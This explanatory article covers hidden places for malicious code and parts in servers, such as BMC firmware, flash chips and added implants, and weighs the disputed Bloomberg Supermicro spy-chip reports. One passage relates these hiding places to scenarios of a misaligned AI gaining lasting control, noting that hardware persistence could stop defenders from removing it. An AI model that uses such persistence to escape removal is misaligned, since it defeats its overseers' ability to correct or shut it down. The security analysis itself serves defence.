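# Covert hardware implants in servers: the disputed Supermicro reports, what has been demonstrated, and what AI takeover scenarios may assume

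## Where malicious code or parts can hide in a server

A hardware implant is a component that someone secretly adds to a circuit board, cable or connector after the manufacturer has approved its design. Implants became widely known in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden spy chips on the server motherboards of the American company Supermicro. The companies it named denied the story, and nobody has shown such a chip in public. Much of the argument since then has been about two technical questions that are easy to confuse, namely which parts of a server keep their contents when an administrator wipes the machine, and who could get close enough to change them.

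### Two computers on one board

A server is a computer that sits in a rack in a data centre, usually without its own screen or keyboard. Its main processor, or host processor, runs the operating system and the owner's programs. When the power comes on, the processor first runs firmware, which is software stored on a device's own memory chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. The main processor's boot firmware (BIOS on older machines, UEFI on newer ones) is stored in a flash chip, a small memory chip on the motherboard. This firmware gets the memory and disks working, then loads the operating system from disk and hands control to it. Because the firmware is on the flash chip, erasing the disk doesn't remove it.

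A server has a second, much smaller computer beside its main processor, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It lets administrators restart a stuck machine or reinstall its operating system over the network, so they don't have to walk up to each one in a data centre. A. Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, explained this in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* and then examined the BMC firmware for the Supermicro board that Bloomberg had pictured. The BMC had a single 400 MHz processor core, roughly comparable to a mobile phone from the mid-2000s. It appeared to run its own copy of Linux, and the full firmware image was exactly 32 mebibytes, a common size for a flash chip.

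The BMC also has its own access to the network. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) described two arrangements. In one, the BMC has a separate socket and cable, which the owner can connect to an isolated management network. In the other, it shares the server's ordinary network card, so both computers use the same cable and are subject to the same access rules, which somebody wrote only for the server. Years before anyone plans the network, the board's designer decides which arrangements are possible.

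These are only the parts that matter most to the dispute. In a draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* for the US standards institute NIST, Regenscheid (2017) wrote that some systems contain tens or even hundreds of small programmable controllers. Network cards, graphics processors and drives have firmware, and so do some power supplies and fans.

### Why the BMC is a prized target

A BMC runs whenever the server has mains power, even before the main processor has executed any firmware and after someone shuts the server down. According to Moore, only cutting the mains supply stops it. Security software on the host can't monitor the BMC because it is a separate computer.

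The BMC can also install an operating system by imitating a USB drive, and the main processor boots from whatever the drive contains. Administrators use this feature to set up machines remotely, and an intruder who controls the BMC can use it too. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers for AI work rely on BMCs, had its own security team test what else such an intruder could do. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the team used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the start-up settings and get a command prompt on the host without a password. The team also wrote to the host's flash chip from the BMC, which let them switch off Secure Boot, the check that stops a processor from starting unapproved software.

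On many boards the BMC can read main memory too. Because it supplies the picture for the remote screen, it is connected to PCI Express, the fast connection that graphics and network cards use. Devices on that connection can often read and write memory without involving the operating system. The extent of this access depends on the model. Moore describes a BMC made by HPE, the iLO 4, with a permanent 16-megabyte window onto the host's memory, which researchers used in 2019 to recover the encryption keys of the NotPetya malware from a locked machine. Memory is harder to reach on Supermicro boards with BMC chips from ASPEED, because an intruder has to change protective settings and restart the host first, and the host's own memory protection may still block the attempt.

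*Much Ado About Hardware Implants* (Wood, 2018), written for the security firm NCC Group, called the BMC "the most privileged security domain in the system". In advice on protecting BMCs, the NSA (2023) warned that intruders could use them to disable security features, alter stored data and spread implants across a network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), which issued the advice with the NSA, said that operators often overlook BMC passwords, updates and network separation.

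### Five levels of persistence

Persistence is an intruder's ability to keep access through restarts, reinstallation and repair. Remediation is what defenders do to remove the intruder, from reinstalling software to replacing machines. An intruder's persistence depends on which remedy the defenders are prepared to use, so this section pairs each hiding place with the remedy for it.

| Level | What the intruder changes | Access the intruder needs | What removes it |
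|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Files on the disk | A software break-in | Wiping the disk and reinstalling |
| Host firmware | The main processor's flash chip | Administrator rights plus weak write protection, or control of the BMC | Rewriting that flash chip |
| BMC firmware | The BMC's flash chip | A BMC password or flaw, or on some models administrator rights on the host | Rewriting that flash chip from outside |
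| Added part | The board, a cable or a connector | Hands on the hardware, in the factory or on the way to the buyer | Replacing the board or other altered item |
| Changed chip | The circuitry inside a chip | A place in the chip's design or manufacture | Replacing the chip model |

Ordinary malware sits in the operating system and can be removed by reinstalling it, but malicious code in the host firmware survives a reinstall. In September 2018, shortly before the Bloomberg story, the security company ESET (2018) described a firmware implant (malicious code in a device's firmware, with no physical change to the device) that it named LoJax. The hacking group Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, had written it into at least one victim's flash chip using only software. One tool read the machine's low-level settings, and another copied the firmware out of the chip. A third added a malicious module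 to the copy and wrote it back, exploiting a known flaw if the chip's write protection blocked it. The altered firmware then put the group's malware onto the Windows disk during start-up, so reinstalling Windows or even replacing the disk did not get rid of it. To remove the implant, ESET recommended manually rewriting the flash chip with a clean image for that exact motherboard, or else replacing the motherboard.

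Servers offer another way to reach that chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of an attack on AMD server processors, assumes that someone with full control of the host can rewrite the boot firmware through the BMC or UEFI's command line. Some machines now have a "root of trust" chip to defend against this. *Mjolnir* (2026) explains that such a chip can check the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. But the chip also runs firmware, which *Mjolnir* searches for vulnerabilities.

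An attacker can reach the BMC's firmware by more routes. Moore lists the network, where the intruder needs a password or a flaw to exploit; the host, where administrator rights can be enough; and the board's internal management connections, which a counterfeit part or a second-hand card could use. His internet scan found more than 80,000 BMCs that anyone could reach. But he says that getting from control of a running BMC to its firmware is "tough", and that getting to the host is tougher still, so an exposed BMC does not necessarily give an attacker a permanent foothold.

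Installing a new operating system or replacing the disk does not remove malicious code from the BMC's flash chip. An official firmware update may not remove it either, because the BMC carries out the update and reports the result. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE's iLO 4 in 2021, faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place. It is safer to rewrite the chip with a separate device. On some machines the BMC can rewrite the host's flash chip, and on some the host can write to the BMC's memory, so if a defender cleans only one, the other may reinfect it. It seems wiser to cut the mains power and rewrite both chips.

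In the 2018 talk *Modchips of the State*, the security researcher Trammell Hudson considered an implant on the line between the BMC and its flash chip, which would alter the firmware as it passes. The flash chip itself would still hold the correct contents, so comparing it with a clean copy would find nothing. Replacing the flash chip would not remove the implant, although a very different firmware version might stop it from working. The defender has to find and remove the added part, or replace the board with one the intruder never touched.

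Installing an implant takes physical access, which an attacker can get in two main ways. Factory insertion means adding the implant while the board is being made, before anyone knows which buyer will receive it. Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to a chosen buyer, altering it and sending it on. Wood points out that the two leave different traces. Someone who alters a finished board has to attach the implant with wires that a trained eye can see, but someone who changes the board's design before production leaves almost nothing that outsiders could notice without the original plans. A government could readily afford an implant. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) cites estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang that range from the low tens of thousands of dollars for a simpler implant to the middle hundreds of thousands for a very small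 one.

The deepest hiding place is the circuitry inside a chip. A malicious change made there during design or manufacture is called a hardware trojan. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, notes that someone can add a back door to a chip at the factory even when its design is secure. A replacement board with the same model of chip may contain the same trojan, so the defender needs a different model, or at least chips from a source the intruder did not reach. Hardware trojans are also hard to detect. A computer can check a program's digital signature before running it, but bunnie (2019), in *Supply Chain Security Talk*, observes that hardware has no equivalent. Checking a chip as thoroughly would mean taking it apart to inspect every transistor and wire, and it probably wouldn't work afterwards.

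The most important division is between BMC firmware and the added part. An intruder can reach everything on the software side remotely, and defenders can repair it on the machines they already own. On the hardware side, someone has to handle the equipment or work where it is made, and defenders have to buy replacements. The definition of recovery in Regenscheid's draft has the same limit, covering only firmware and critical data. Defenders who can't tell where an intruder is hiding can clear the first four levels by replacing the boards and disks at the same time, provided that the new equipment is clean and the intruder has no other way back in.

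### Possible, used, and used across a fleet

People who argue about implants often conflate three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that an implant is possible, that somebody used one, and that somebody could use one across a whole fleet of servers.

A working prototype shows that an implant is possible, but not that anyone has used one. Wood and Hudson both concluded in 2018 that the kind of implant Bloomberg described could work, and both declined to say that anyone had planted it. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, went further, calling the attack plausible but saying he did not think it was real.

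A claim that somebody used an implant needs to be supported by an implanted board that outsiders can examine, by documents, or by witnesses who can give details. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019) relied on classified documents to argue that the danger of Chinese tampering with hardware supply chains is real even though the Bloomberg story is highly disputed. Schneier cites the NSA's interference with Cisco routers on their way to the Syrian telephone company. Cases like that make it easier to believe that a government would try such a thing, but they can't establish that anyone did it to Supermicro.

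Use across a fleet is the most demanding of the three, and a single altered machine does little to support it. Joe FitzPatrick, who works in hardware security, wrote in Securing Hardware's *hardware implants* that putting malicious software on 10,000 systems is a job for a system administrator, but putting malicious hardware in them is first a staffing problem. Factory insertion avoids this by putting the part on every board, but then the intruder can't choose who receives it. If ten million altered motherboards all contacted the same server, everyone would notice, and FitzPatrick said he had no solution to that. Firmware spreads far more easily. NVIDIA's team warns of hidden, lasting access to an entire fleet through its BMCs, which would come from software flaws rather than an added part.

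Hiding places matter in takeover scenarios, which are written accounts of how a misaligned AI system might gain lasting control of computers, infrastructure or society, because defenders can undo a seizure if they can clean or replace their machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, already treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. Rewriting enough flash chips might remove an AI system that was only in the software, but if it had got into the hardware, the defenders might have to replace the machines.

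## The case that Supermicro boards were tampered with

Almost everything the public has heard about implants in Supermicro servers comes from two Bloomberg reporters, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. They published their first story, *The Big Hack*, on 4 October 2018, and a second, about a different implant, five days later. A sequel, *The Long Hack*, followed in February 2021. The articles cover several incidents, and in some of them nobody claimed to have found an added part, so two people who believe "the Supermicro story" may believe quite different things.

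### The October 2018 report

Supermicro, based in San Jose, California, designs servers and relies on contractors in China to make many of its motherboards. *The China SuperMicro Hack* (Weaver, 2018), an analysis published the day the first story came out, put the company's sales at over $2 billion a year and noted that other firms build its machines into their own products.

One of those firms was Elemental Technologies of Portland, Oregon, which sold servers for compressing video. According to Robertson and Riley, Amazon was considering buying Elemental in 2015 and hired an outside company to review its security. The first results were worrying enough that Elemental's staff sent several servers to Ontario for testing. On the motherboards, the testers found a part about the size of a grain of rice that was not in the original design. Amazon told the US authorities. The find mattered beyond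 the purchase because the Defense Department, the CIA's drone operations and Navy warships all used Elemental's servers.

The part was reportedly connected to the server's BMC and was too small to hold much of a program. According to Bloomberg, it only had to change the server's instructions enough to make the machine contact another computer on the internet and accept more code from it. Weaver pointed out that the attackers could then ignore most of the machines that contacted them and wait for a valuable one.

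Robertson and Riley wrote that a unit of the People's Liberation Army had arranged for the chip to be inserted at factories run by Supermicro's subcontractors. According to Weaver's summary, Chinese intelligence bribed, threatened or cajoled at least four of these factories into adding the chip to the motherboard's design. Changing the design would have let the attackers avoid visible rewiring. The operation supposedly lasted two years and ended in 2015.

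One official told the reporters that investigators had found almost 30 affected companies, including a major bank, government contractors and Apple. Three senior people at Apple said that it had also found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in the summer of 2015. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story, but Supermicro's shares fell 41% in a day.

Seventeen people confirmed the tampering or other parts of the account, all anonymously. Six were current or former senior national security officials, two worked at Amazon's cloud business and three were the Apple insiders. Bloomberg gave much less detail about the other six. The officials began talking to the reporters under President Obama and continued under President Trump, so the story did not come from a single leak.

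Some of the 17 sources described the attack on Elemental, some described what happened at Apple, and some knew about the government's investigation, so the number is not a count of eyewitnesses. One official gave the figure of almost 30 companies. The reporters did not say how many of the 17 had handled an altered board, or seen a photograph or a laboratory report, which makes the story much harder for outsiders to judge. Riley said the next day that physical evidence existed and that it would be hard to keep more from emerging. The technology writer Gruber (2021) quoted this remark against him more than two years later.

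### The implant in the network connector

The second story had a named source, Yossi Appleboum, who said he had inspected an altered server himself. He had served in the technology unit of Israeli army intelligence and was joint head of Sepio Systems, a Maryland company that looks for rogue hardware. A large American telecommunications company had hired Sepio to scan several data centres. Bloomberg did not name this client because Appleboum had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he gave the reporters documents and analysis. The Los Angeles Times (2018) also ran the story, including his account of how Sepio made the discovery.

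Sepio's software looks at the lowest levels of network traffic, including electrical signals such as power consumption. It showed one Supermicro server as two devices. The real server communicated in one way and something else in another, but all the traffic appeared to come from the same trusted machine, so it passed the security filters. Appleboum inspected the server with the client's technicians. He said that its Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable, had metal sides instead of the plastic ones he expected, and that the metal was there to carry heat away from a chip hidden inside. Sepio alerted the client's security team in August 2018, and the team removed the server.

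This implant was different from the one in the first story. It was in a connector at the edge of the board, dated from several years later, and had no reported link to the BMC, so it can't confirm what the testers found in Elemental's servers. But if Appleboum was right, somebody had tampered with at least one Supermicro server, which is much of what the first story's critics doubted.

Three experts who had analysed foreign implants for the Defense Department told Bloomberg that Sepio's detection method was sound, but there is no sign that they examined the server. Sepio could not study the chip after the client took the machine away, so Appleboum never established what it did. He also had a commercial interest, because his company sold a way to detect implants.

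It is even less certain where the tampering happened. Appleboum concluded from his inspection that somebody had modified the server at the factory, and he said that Western intelligence contacts had traced it to a subcontractor in Guangzhou, in southern China. In a later interview with the trade site ServeTheHome, *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, he guessed that most hardware tampering happens after manufacture. He said that an attack at a factory leaves investigators with a name and address, whereas a technician or shipper who swaps a part is much harder to trace. He mentioned an investigation outside the United States in which a man had taken money to switch boxes during shipment. These statements can both be true, since one is about a particular server and the other about tampering in general. But the claim that this server was modified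 at the factory depends on one visual inspection and on contacts whom nobody else can question.

Appleboum was angry about how Bloomberg had used his work. He told ServeTheHome that he had found similar manipulations in equipment from several large American brands, including network switches, and that Supermicro was innocent. He did not withdraw the finding, but he complained that Bloomberg had presented an industry-wide problem as one company's. If he was right, the danger is wider than the first story suggested.

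### The 2021 sequel

Robertson and Riley published a much longer history in February 2021. By then they had interviewed more than 50 people from law enforcement, the military, Congress, intelligence agencies and business. They wrote that their 2018 story had covered only part of a chain of events in which US officials discovered repeated Chinese manipulation of Supermicro's products and mostly kept quiet about it.

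In the earliest Supermicro incident, in 2010, Defense Department security staff found thousands of Supermicro servers sending information about themselves and their networks to China. Six former senior officials described the investigation. The malicious instructions were in the boot firmware and loaded into memory whenever a server was switched on. The officials said that the code gave China a partial map of the department's unclassified networks but no details of military operations. US leaders decided to leave the code running, with countermeasures in place, while they tried to work out its purpose.

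In the second incident, in 2014, a Chinese hacking group got into the chipmaker Intel's network through a single server that had downloaded malware from Supermicro's update site for customers. According to accounts of a presentation that Intel later gave to others in the industry, the firmware was clean and the malware came in the same download. Intel acknowledged that it had dealt with a problem that year and said its network and data were not harmed. The incident did not involve altered hardware, and it is the only one in the sequel that the victim confirmed even in outline.

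The third reported incident is the first to involve an added chip. Robertson and Riley wrote that in 2015 the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip, containing code for a back door, in one manufacturer's servers. Mukul Kumar, then chief security officer of the chip designer Altera, said he had heard such a warning at an unclassified briefing. He remembered the officials describing a chip that was not supposed to be on the board and that communicated with China.

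Other people spoke about added chips under their own names. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said US Air Force officials had briefed him about chips on Supermicro motherboards because they wanted to keep Supermicro equipment out of a contract his employer might bid for. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* reproduces a passage in which Quinn said the attackers had built the chip into the board's design, rather than soldering it onto a stolen board in a hotel room, and knew the board well enough to get it through quality tests. Mike Janke, an investor, said two security companies he advised had examined tampered boards for the FBI in 2018 and confirmed the added chips. Darren Mott, a retired FBI counterintelligence official, said a colleague in the bureau had described the extra component to him.

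The sequel also reported, citing five former officials, that around 2012 the FBI began monitoring the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers, using warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. To get such a warrant, the government has to persuade a secret court that there is probable cause to think the target is working for a foreign power. If the officials were right, the suspicion of infiltration was serious enough to convince a judge. But the monitoring began about three years before anyone supposedly found the chips in Elemental's servers, and the reporters could not say how the investigation ended.

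The incidents look like this when sorted by what the attackers changed:

| Incident | Kind of tampering | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2010 | Malicious code in the boot firmware | Six former officials, unnamed |
| Intel, 2014 | Malware from an update site | People who knew of Intel's presentation; Intel acknowledged a problem |
| Elemental and Apple, 2015 | Added chip | Officials and company insiders, unnamed |
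| FBI warnings, 2015 | Added chip | Kumar, from a briefing |
| Air Force briefing, date withheld | Added chip | Quinn, from the officials who briefed him |
| FBI tests, 2018 | Added chip | Janke, from companies he advised |
| Telecommunications company, 2018 | Implant in a network connector | Appleboum, from his own inspection |

The Defense Department and Intel incidents are fairly good evidence that Chinese hackers targeted Supermicro's customers for years. They give little support to the claim that somebody added chips to the boards, because neither attack required any change to the hardware.

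The story of added chips may have begun with someone calling an ordinary flash chip that held malicious code a "malicious chip". A reader who commented on Schneier's post suggested that the truth had changed in this way as people passed it on. That is reasonable to suspect of an anonymous source with little technical knowledge. It fits Kumar and Quinn less well, because both had worked in security at technology companies and both described an extra part that did not belong on the board. For this to explain their accounts, the government officials who briefed them would have to have been mistaken already.

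### Arguments for believing the reports

The main argument for tampering is that many sources described it over several years. Bloomberg's reporters began hearing about altered Supermicro boards before 2017 and were still finding people to confirm the account in 2021, some of whom agreed to be named. The sources came from the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and private companies, and had no obvious common motive for inventing it. One or two of them could have been confused, but it is harder to believe that dozens were.

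That argument depends on the sources being independent, and they may not have been. Kumar, Quinn and Mott were all repeating what government officials had told them, and Janke was repeating what two companies had found. If the officials all got their information from one FBI investigation, the four accounts amount to one. Matt Tait, a cybersecurity fellow at the University of Texas, complained that the sequel relied on third- and fourth-hand sources and said that Bloomberg should have published any documents it had (Hackett, 2021, *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*). Still, even one real FBI investigation that found added chips would vindicate the central claim. The named sources make it more likely that officials were giving such briefings. Whether the officials were right is a separate question, and Janke's account helps most with it because it includes a laboratory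 examination that somebody could in principle confirm.

The supposed position of the part also counts in the story's favour. Bloomberg illustrated the first article with an animation of a Supermicro motherboard, and Markettos, the Cambridge researcher, worked out which model it was. In his analysis for Light Blue Touchpaper, he found that the highlighted part was in an empty space between the BMC and the flash chip that probably held the BMC's firmware. He called this "just the right place" to compromise the BMC. A reporter with no technical source would probably not have picked it. But Markettos added that the animation might only be an artist's idea, and an artist could have taken advice from an expert who had never seen an altered board.

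The companies' behavior provides some circumstantial evidence. In *Still Rattled*, a post on the national security blog Emptywheel, Rayne (2018) noted that Apple and Amazon had both changed their dealings with Supermicro within a fairly short period, and saw no sign that any of the three had sued Bloomberg for libel. A lawsuit would have let Bloomberg's lawyers question the companies' staff under oath. None of the other companies on the supposed list of almost 30 had publicly backed up the denials.

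Each of these facts has other explanations. Weaver recalled that Apple had dropped Supermicro's servers in 2016, amid rumours of sabotaged boot firmware, though Apple denied at the time that there had been a security incident. A firmware problem would explain Apple's decision without any added chip. Large companies rarely sue newspapers, since they would probably have to prove that the publisher knew the story was false or was reckless about it. A company that Bloomberg never named had no accusation to answer. Together, these facts are perhaps a slight reason to believe that the boards were tampered with.

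Rayne also answered the objection that an attacker at the factory can't choose the buyers. Supermicro customised servers for large customers. If Apple or Amazon ordered boards made to its own specification, the factory would have handled them as a separate, identifiable batch, and the attackers could have altered only those. Rayne noted that nobody seemed to have asked the companies whether they had placed such orders. Targeting a custom batch would make the attack more practical and leave fewer altered boards for outsiders to find.

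Supporters cite secrecy to explain why no government agency has confirmed the story. Weaver compared the position of US intelligence with the legend that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry to protect the secret of British codebreaking. If officials had warned every affected company, China would have learned that they knew, and the FBI might have lost its investigation. The second story, as printed in the Los Angeles Times, said that counterintelligence cases are among the FBI's most closely held, and cited people familiar with this one who said that the Department of Homeland Security might not have been involved. If so, the department's statement that it had no reason to doubt the companies would be sincere but weak evidence against the story. Norway's national security authority said that it had known of "an issue" with Supermicro products since June 2018, but could not confirm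 Bloomberg's details.

Secrecy is a good explanation for silence before October 2018, but a weaker one after that, because China could read the article too. Weaver thought at the time that the NSA could now safely warn the victims, companies would start testing their servers, and independent confirmation would arrive within a few weeks. Officials might have had other reasons to stay quiet, such as protecting an informant or a way of intercepting messages, but supporters have to assume that those reasons lasted for years.

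Bloomberg has never retracted the story, despite demands from Supermicro, Apple and Amazon. Its editors, unlike outsiders, know who the sources are and what they said, and they chose to publish a second long investigation when they could have let the matter drop. This suggests that they believed their reporters. It is weaker evidence that the reporters were right, since a retraction would have been humiliating. Hackett also noticed that the sequel did not develop the claims about Apple and Amazon, the most prominent alleged victims in the 2018 story, and mentioned those companies only to report that they had asked for a retraction.

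The security writer Bruce Schneier is the best-known skeptic to change his mind. In *Another Bloomberg Story about Supply-Chain Hardware Attacks from China* (Schneier, 2018), a post from the week after the first report, he said he had no idea what was true and his only hesitation was the lack of a photograph of the implant. By the end of November he had decided that the story wasn't real, partly for that reason and partly because there were easier ways to put a back door into network equipment. The day after the sequel appeared, he quoted those doubts and wrote, "I seem to have been wrong."

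Schneier had changed his mind, but cautiously. There was still no photograph, and he quoted Quinn's account of the Air Force briefing as his reason. In the comments he added that he had more to go on than Bloomberg's reporting, because he knew that the Defense Department believed the threat was real and was funding research into defences. The funding is evidence that officials took hardware tampering seriously, but not that any of them had a Supermicro board with an extra chip on it. Weaver, who had found the original report plausible and expected confirmation within weeks, replied under the same post that he didn't believe the new one and wouldn't until other news organisations had confirmed it.

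## The case that no chip was planted

People who reject the Supermicro story disagree about what Bloomberg got wrong. Some think nothing happened. Others think Supermicro's customers did have a problem with firmware or a software update, which turned into a story about a chip as people retold it. The evidence that nothing happened is mostly denials. Their wording matters, because saying you have seen no evidence of a chip is a weaker claim than saying there was no chip.

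### What the companies denied

On the day the story came out, Apple (2018) published a statement that it "has never found malicious chips, 'hardware manipulations' or vulnerabilities purposely planted in any server". Apple also said that it had never been in contact with the FBI about such an incident and knew of no investigation. It disputed smaller details too, saying that its voice assistant, Siri, had never run on servers bought from Supermicro, and that Topsy, a search company it owned, had used about 2,000 of them rather than 7,000.

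Four days later George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice president for corporate information security, wrote to the commerce committees of both houses of Congress. In the letter, which CRN's *Apple Sends Letter To Congress Denying China Hack* includes in full, he wrote that Apple's investigations "directly contradict every consequential assertion made in the article", and that Bloomberg had offered only "vague secondhand accounts" when Apple asked for details of the chips. The altered servers were supposedly contacting computers outside Apple's network. Stathakopoulos wrote that Apple's security tools constantly look for that kind of traffic and that "nothing was ever found".

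Steve Schmidt, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, denied Bloomberg's account in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. He wrote that "at no time, past or present" had the company found modified hardware or malicious chips on Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system. Amazon's earlier statement, which Bloomberg had printed, denied only that the company knew of such a problem when it bought Elemental. Schmidt said that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that the report identified no altered hardware, and that Bloomberg's reporters had never seen it. He also said that Amazon had not taken part in any investigation with the government.

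Bloomberg had reported that Amazon found more chips in a Beijing data centre and sold the equipment there to its Chinese partner, Sinnet, to get rid of them. Schmidt called this absurd. He said that Sinnet had owned and run the data centres from the start, and that new Chinese regulations had forced Amazon to transfer the equipment.

Supermicro's denials are narrower, perhaps because it couldn't examine every server it had sold. According to Sverdlik (2018), in *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*, the company said on the first day only that it had never found malicious chips and that no customer had told it of any. About two weeks later it sent its customers a letter and copied in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies. The Register's *Forgotten that Chinese spy chip story?* quotes the letter's central claim: "From everything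 we know and have seen, no malicious hardware chip has been implanted". SecurityWeek's *Super Micro to Customers* quotes another passage, in which the executives mentioned "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen". Supermicro also told Senators Marco Rubio and Richard Blumenthal that it had seen no evidence of tampering, according to Dennis (2018), in *Super Micro Tells Senators No Evidence of Chinese Hardware Hack*.

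Bloomberg answered critics with a statement that Fortune (2018) printed: "We stand by our story and are confident in our reporting and sources."

### What government officials said

The government's statements sound much like the companies', but none of the officials said that the tampering did not happen.

The day after publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments" by Amazon and Apple "at this stage" (Reuters, 2018). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used almost the same words a day later. Neither agency mentioned an inquiry of its own, so their statements add little to what Apple and Amazon had already said.

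Kirstjen Nielsen, the Secretary of Homeland Security, went slightly further at a Senate hearing on 10 October. She said her department did "not have any evidence that supports the article" but was still looking into the matter, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’*. The following week Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, gave a similar answer in CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018): "We've seen no evidence of that, but we're not taking anything for granted".

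Bloomberg said the FBI was running the investigation. The bureau's director, Christopher Wray, told the same Senate hearing to "be careful what you read in this context". When the committee's chairman pressed him on whether the story was accurate, Wray cited the bureau's policy to "neither confirm nor deny the existence of an investigation". *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking* (Voskuhl, 2018) reports that he also asked listeners not to take this as a hint that there was one. Supermicro (2021) later listed Wray among the officials who had "rebutted the story on the record", although he had only advised caution.

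On the day of the hearing, Rob Joyce, the NSA's senior adviser on cybersecurity strategy, told an audience, "We're just befuddled," and said he had no leads to pursue. He asked anyone with first-hand knowledge, or anyone who could "hand us a board", to contact the authorities. He complained that he had so far met only people who had heard the story from someone who had heard it from someone else, and he worried that investigators were "chasing shadows".

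By December, Joyce was saying in CyberScoop's *Supermicro concludes ‘Big Hack’ investigation, says no tampering* that he had "still seen no examples of hardware tampering". Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the NSA's own tampering with Cisco routers, so he presumably meant tampering by other countries. In 2021, according to Supermicro, the agency told Bloomberg that it stood by its 2018 comments. Asked about the sequel, it said that it "cannot confirm" either the incident Bloomberg described or the government's supposed response, which again is not a denial that the incident happened.

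### Supermicro's outside investigation

Supermicro also hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co., to examine its boards, and reported the result in a letter to customers in December 2018. According to the letter, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Super Micro*, the firm tested "a representative sample of our motherboards", including the type of board in Bloomberg's illustration, boards bought by companies named in the article, and more recent ones. The firm examined the boards, ran a range of functional tests, and "found absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware".

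The letter didn't give the number of boards tested, which largely determines how much a clean result proves. If 1% of boards had an added chip, an investigator who picked boards at random and always recognised the chip would have to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The way the firm chose the boards matters too. If the attackers altered only a batch made for one customer, a sample from other batches would be clean however large it was. It isn't clear from the letter whether the boards "purchased by" the named companies had been in their data centres or were new boards of the same kind.

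The result is stronger evidence against the broader version of the story, in which four factories added the chip to the board's design. That change would have put the chip on every board from that production run, so checking even a modest sample from the right factories and years should have revealed some.

Supermicro, which hired the firm and announced its conclusion, badly needed a particular result. The firm still had a reason to report accurately, since an investigations firm depends on its reputation. But outsiders would have more reason to trust the finding if they could read how the firm did the work.

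### How a firmware problem could become a chip

Apple's "best guess" was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. A driver is software that lets the operating system control a piece of hardware, and reinstalling the operating system normally replaces the driver. Apple concluded that the infection was accidental, not an attack aimed at the company.

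This explanation doesn't match Bloomberg's account very well. The reporters dated Apple's discovery to about May 2015, after the company noticed odd network activity and firmware problems, and one source said Apple then began removing all its Supermicro servers. One infected driver in a laboratory a year later is a much smaller event. The sceptics also disagree about what Apple found in 2016. Apple called it a driver, while Tait, the University of Texas fellow who criticised Bloomberg's sequel, called it a bad firmware update. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware security researcher, thinks Apple found malware in BMC firmware. The disagreement weakens the explanation, but it also shows how easily technical details change when people retell them, even when those people are experts.

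FitzPatrick is the best witness for this view because he was one of the few people Bloomberg named. He knew nothing about the alleged attack and had only explained to Robertson how implants work in general. On the podcast *Risky Business*, in an exchange transcribed by Gruber, he said the story's technical details seemed to come from those conversations and from devices he had built for a conference. He found it strange that Bloomberg's sources had confirmed everything he described, and said, "Either I have excellent foresight or something else is going on."

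He told the reporters his doubts before they published, according to Vice's *The China stealth hacking report just took a major hit*. Peters (2018), in *Source warned Bloomberg off the Apple spy chip story*, quotes his warning: "The approach you are describing is not scalable. It’s not logical." Cult of Mac reported that one of the reporters answered that it sounded crazy but lots of sources had described it. The reply is partly fair, because there are only so many sensible ways to attack a BMC, so an expert's general description would probably resemble a real implant.

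FitzPatrick's notes on Securing Hardware include an early version of one paragraph from the article. It begins "In simplified form, FitzPatrick says" and explains how an implant changes a server's instructions. The published article used much the same explanation to describe what the chips on Supermicro's boards had done, and attributed it to two people familiar with how the chips worked. FitzPatrick suspects that the reporters showed those people the wording and they approved it. If he is right, the article presented a general explanation as testimony about a real device, although nobody lied.

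The position of the part in Bloomberg's animation may have a similar origin. Markettos thought it was just the right place for an attack on the BMC, which seemed to support the story. But in another post on Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick says that in September 2017, 13 months before publication, someone asked him how he would put an implant on a server board in a photograph. He pointed out an empty space meant for another chip and suggested that an implant there would look less conspicuous. He doesn't say who asked. If it was Robertson, the well-chosen position could reflect FitzPatrick's advice, so it is no longer evidence that anyone had seen an altered board.

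In Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack* (2019), FitzPatrick tried to work out which source had said what in Bloomberg's first article. He concluded that most of the detail about Amazon's chips came from one or two people. Bloomberg wrote that one person had seen a report by Amazon's outside contractor, and that another had seen photographs and X-ray images in a later report by Amazon's own security team. FitzPatrick guessed that Amazon had studied what implants could do, and that somebody mistook the study's examples for implants found in Amazon's servers. He also supposed that Amazon had found odd parts on Elemental's boards, told the government, and then decided that they were counterfeit or badly repaired.

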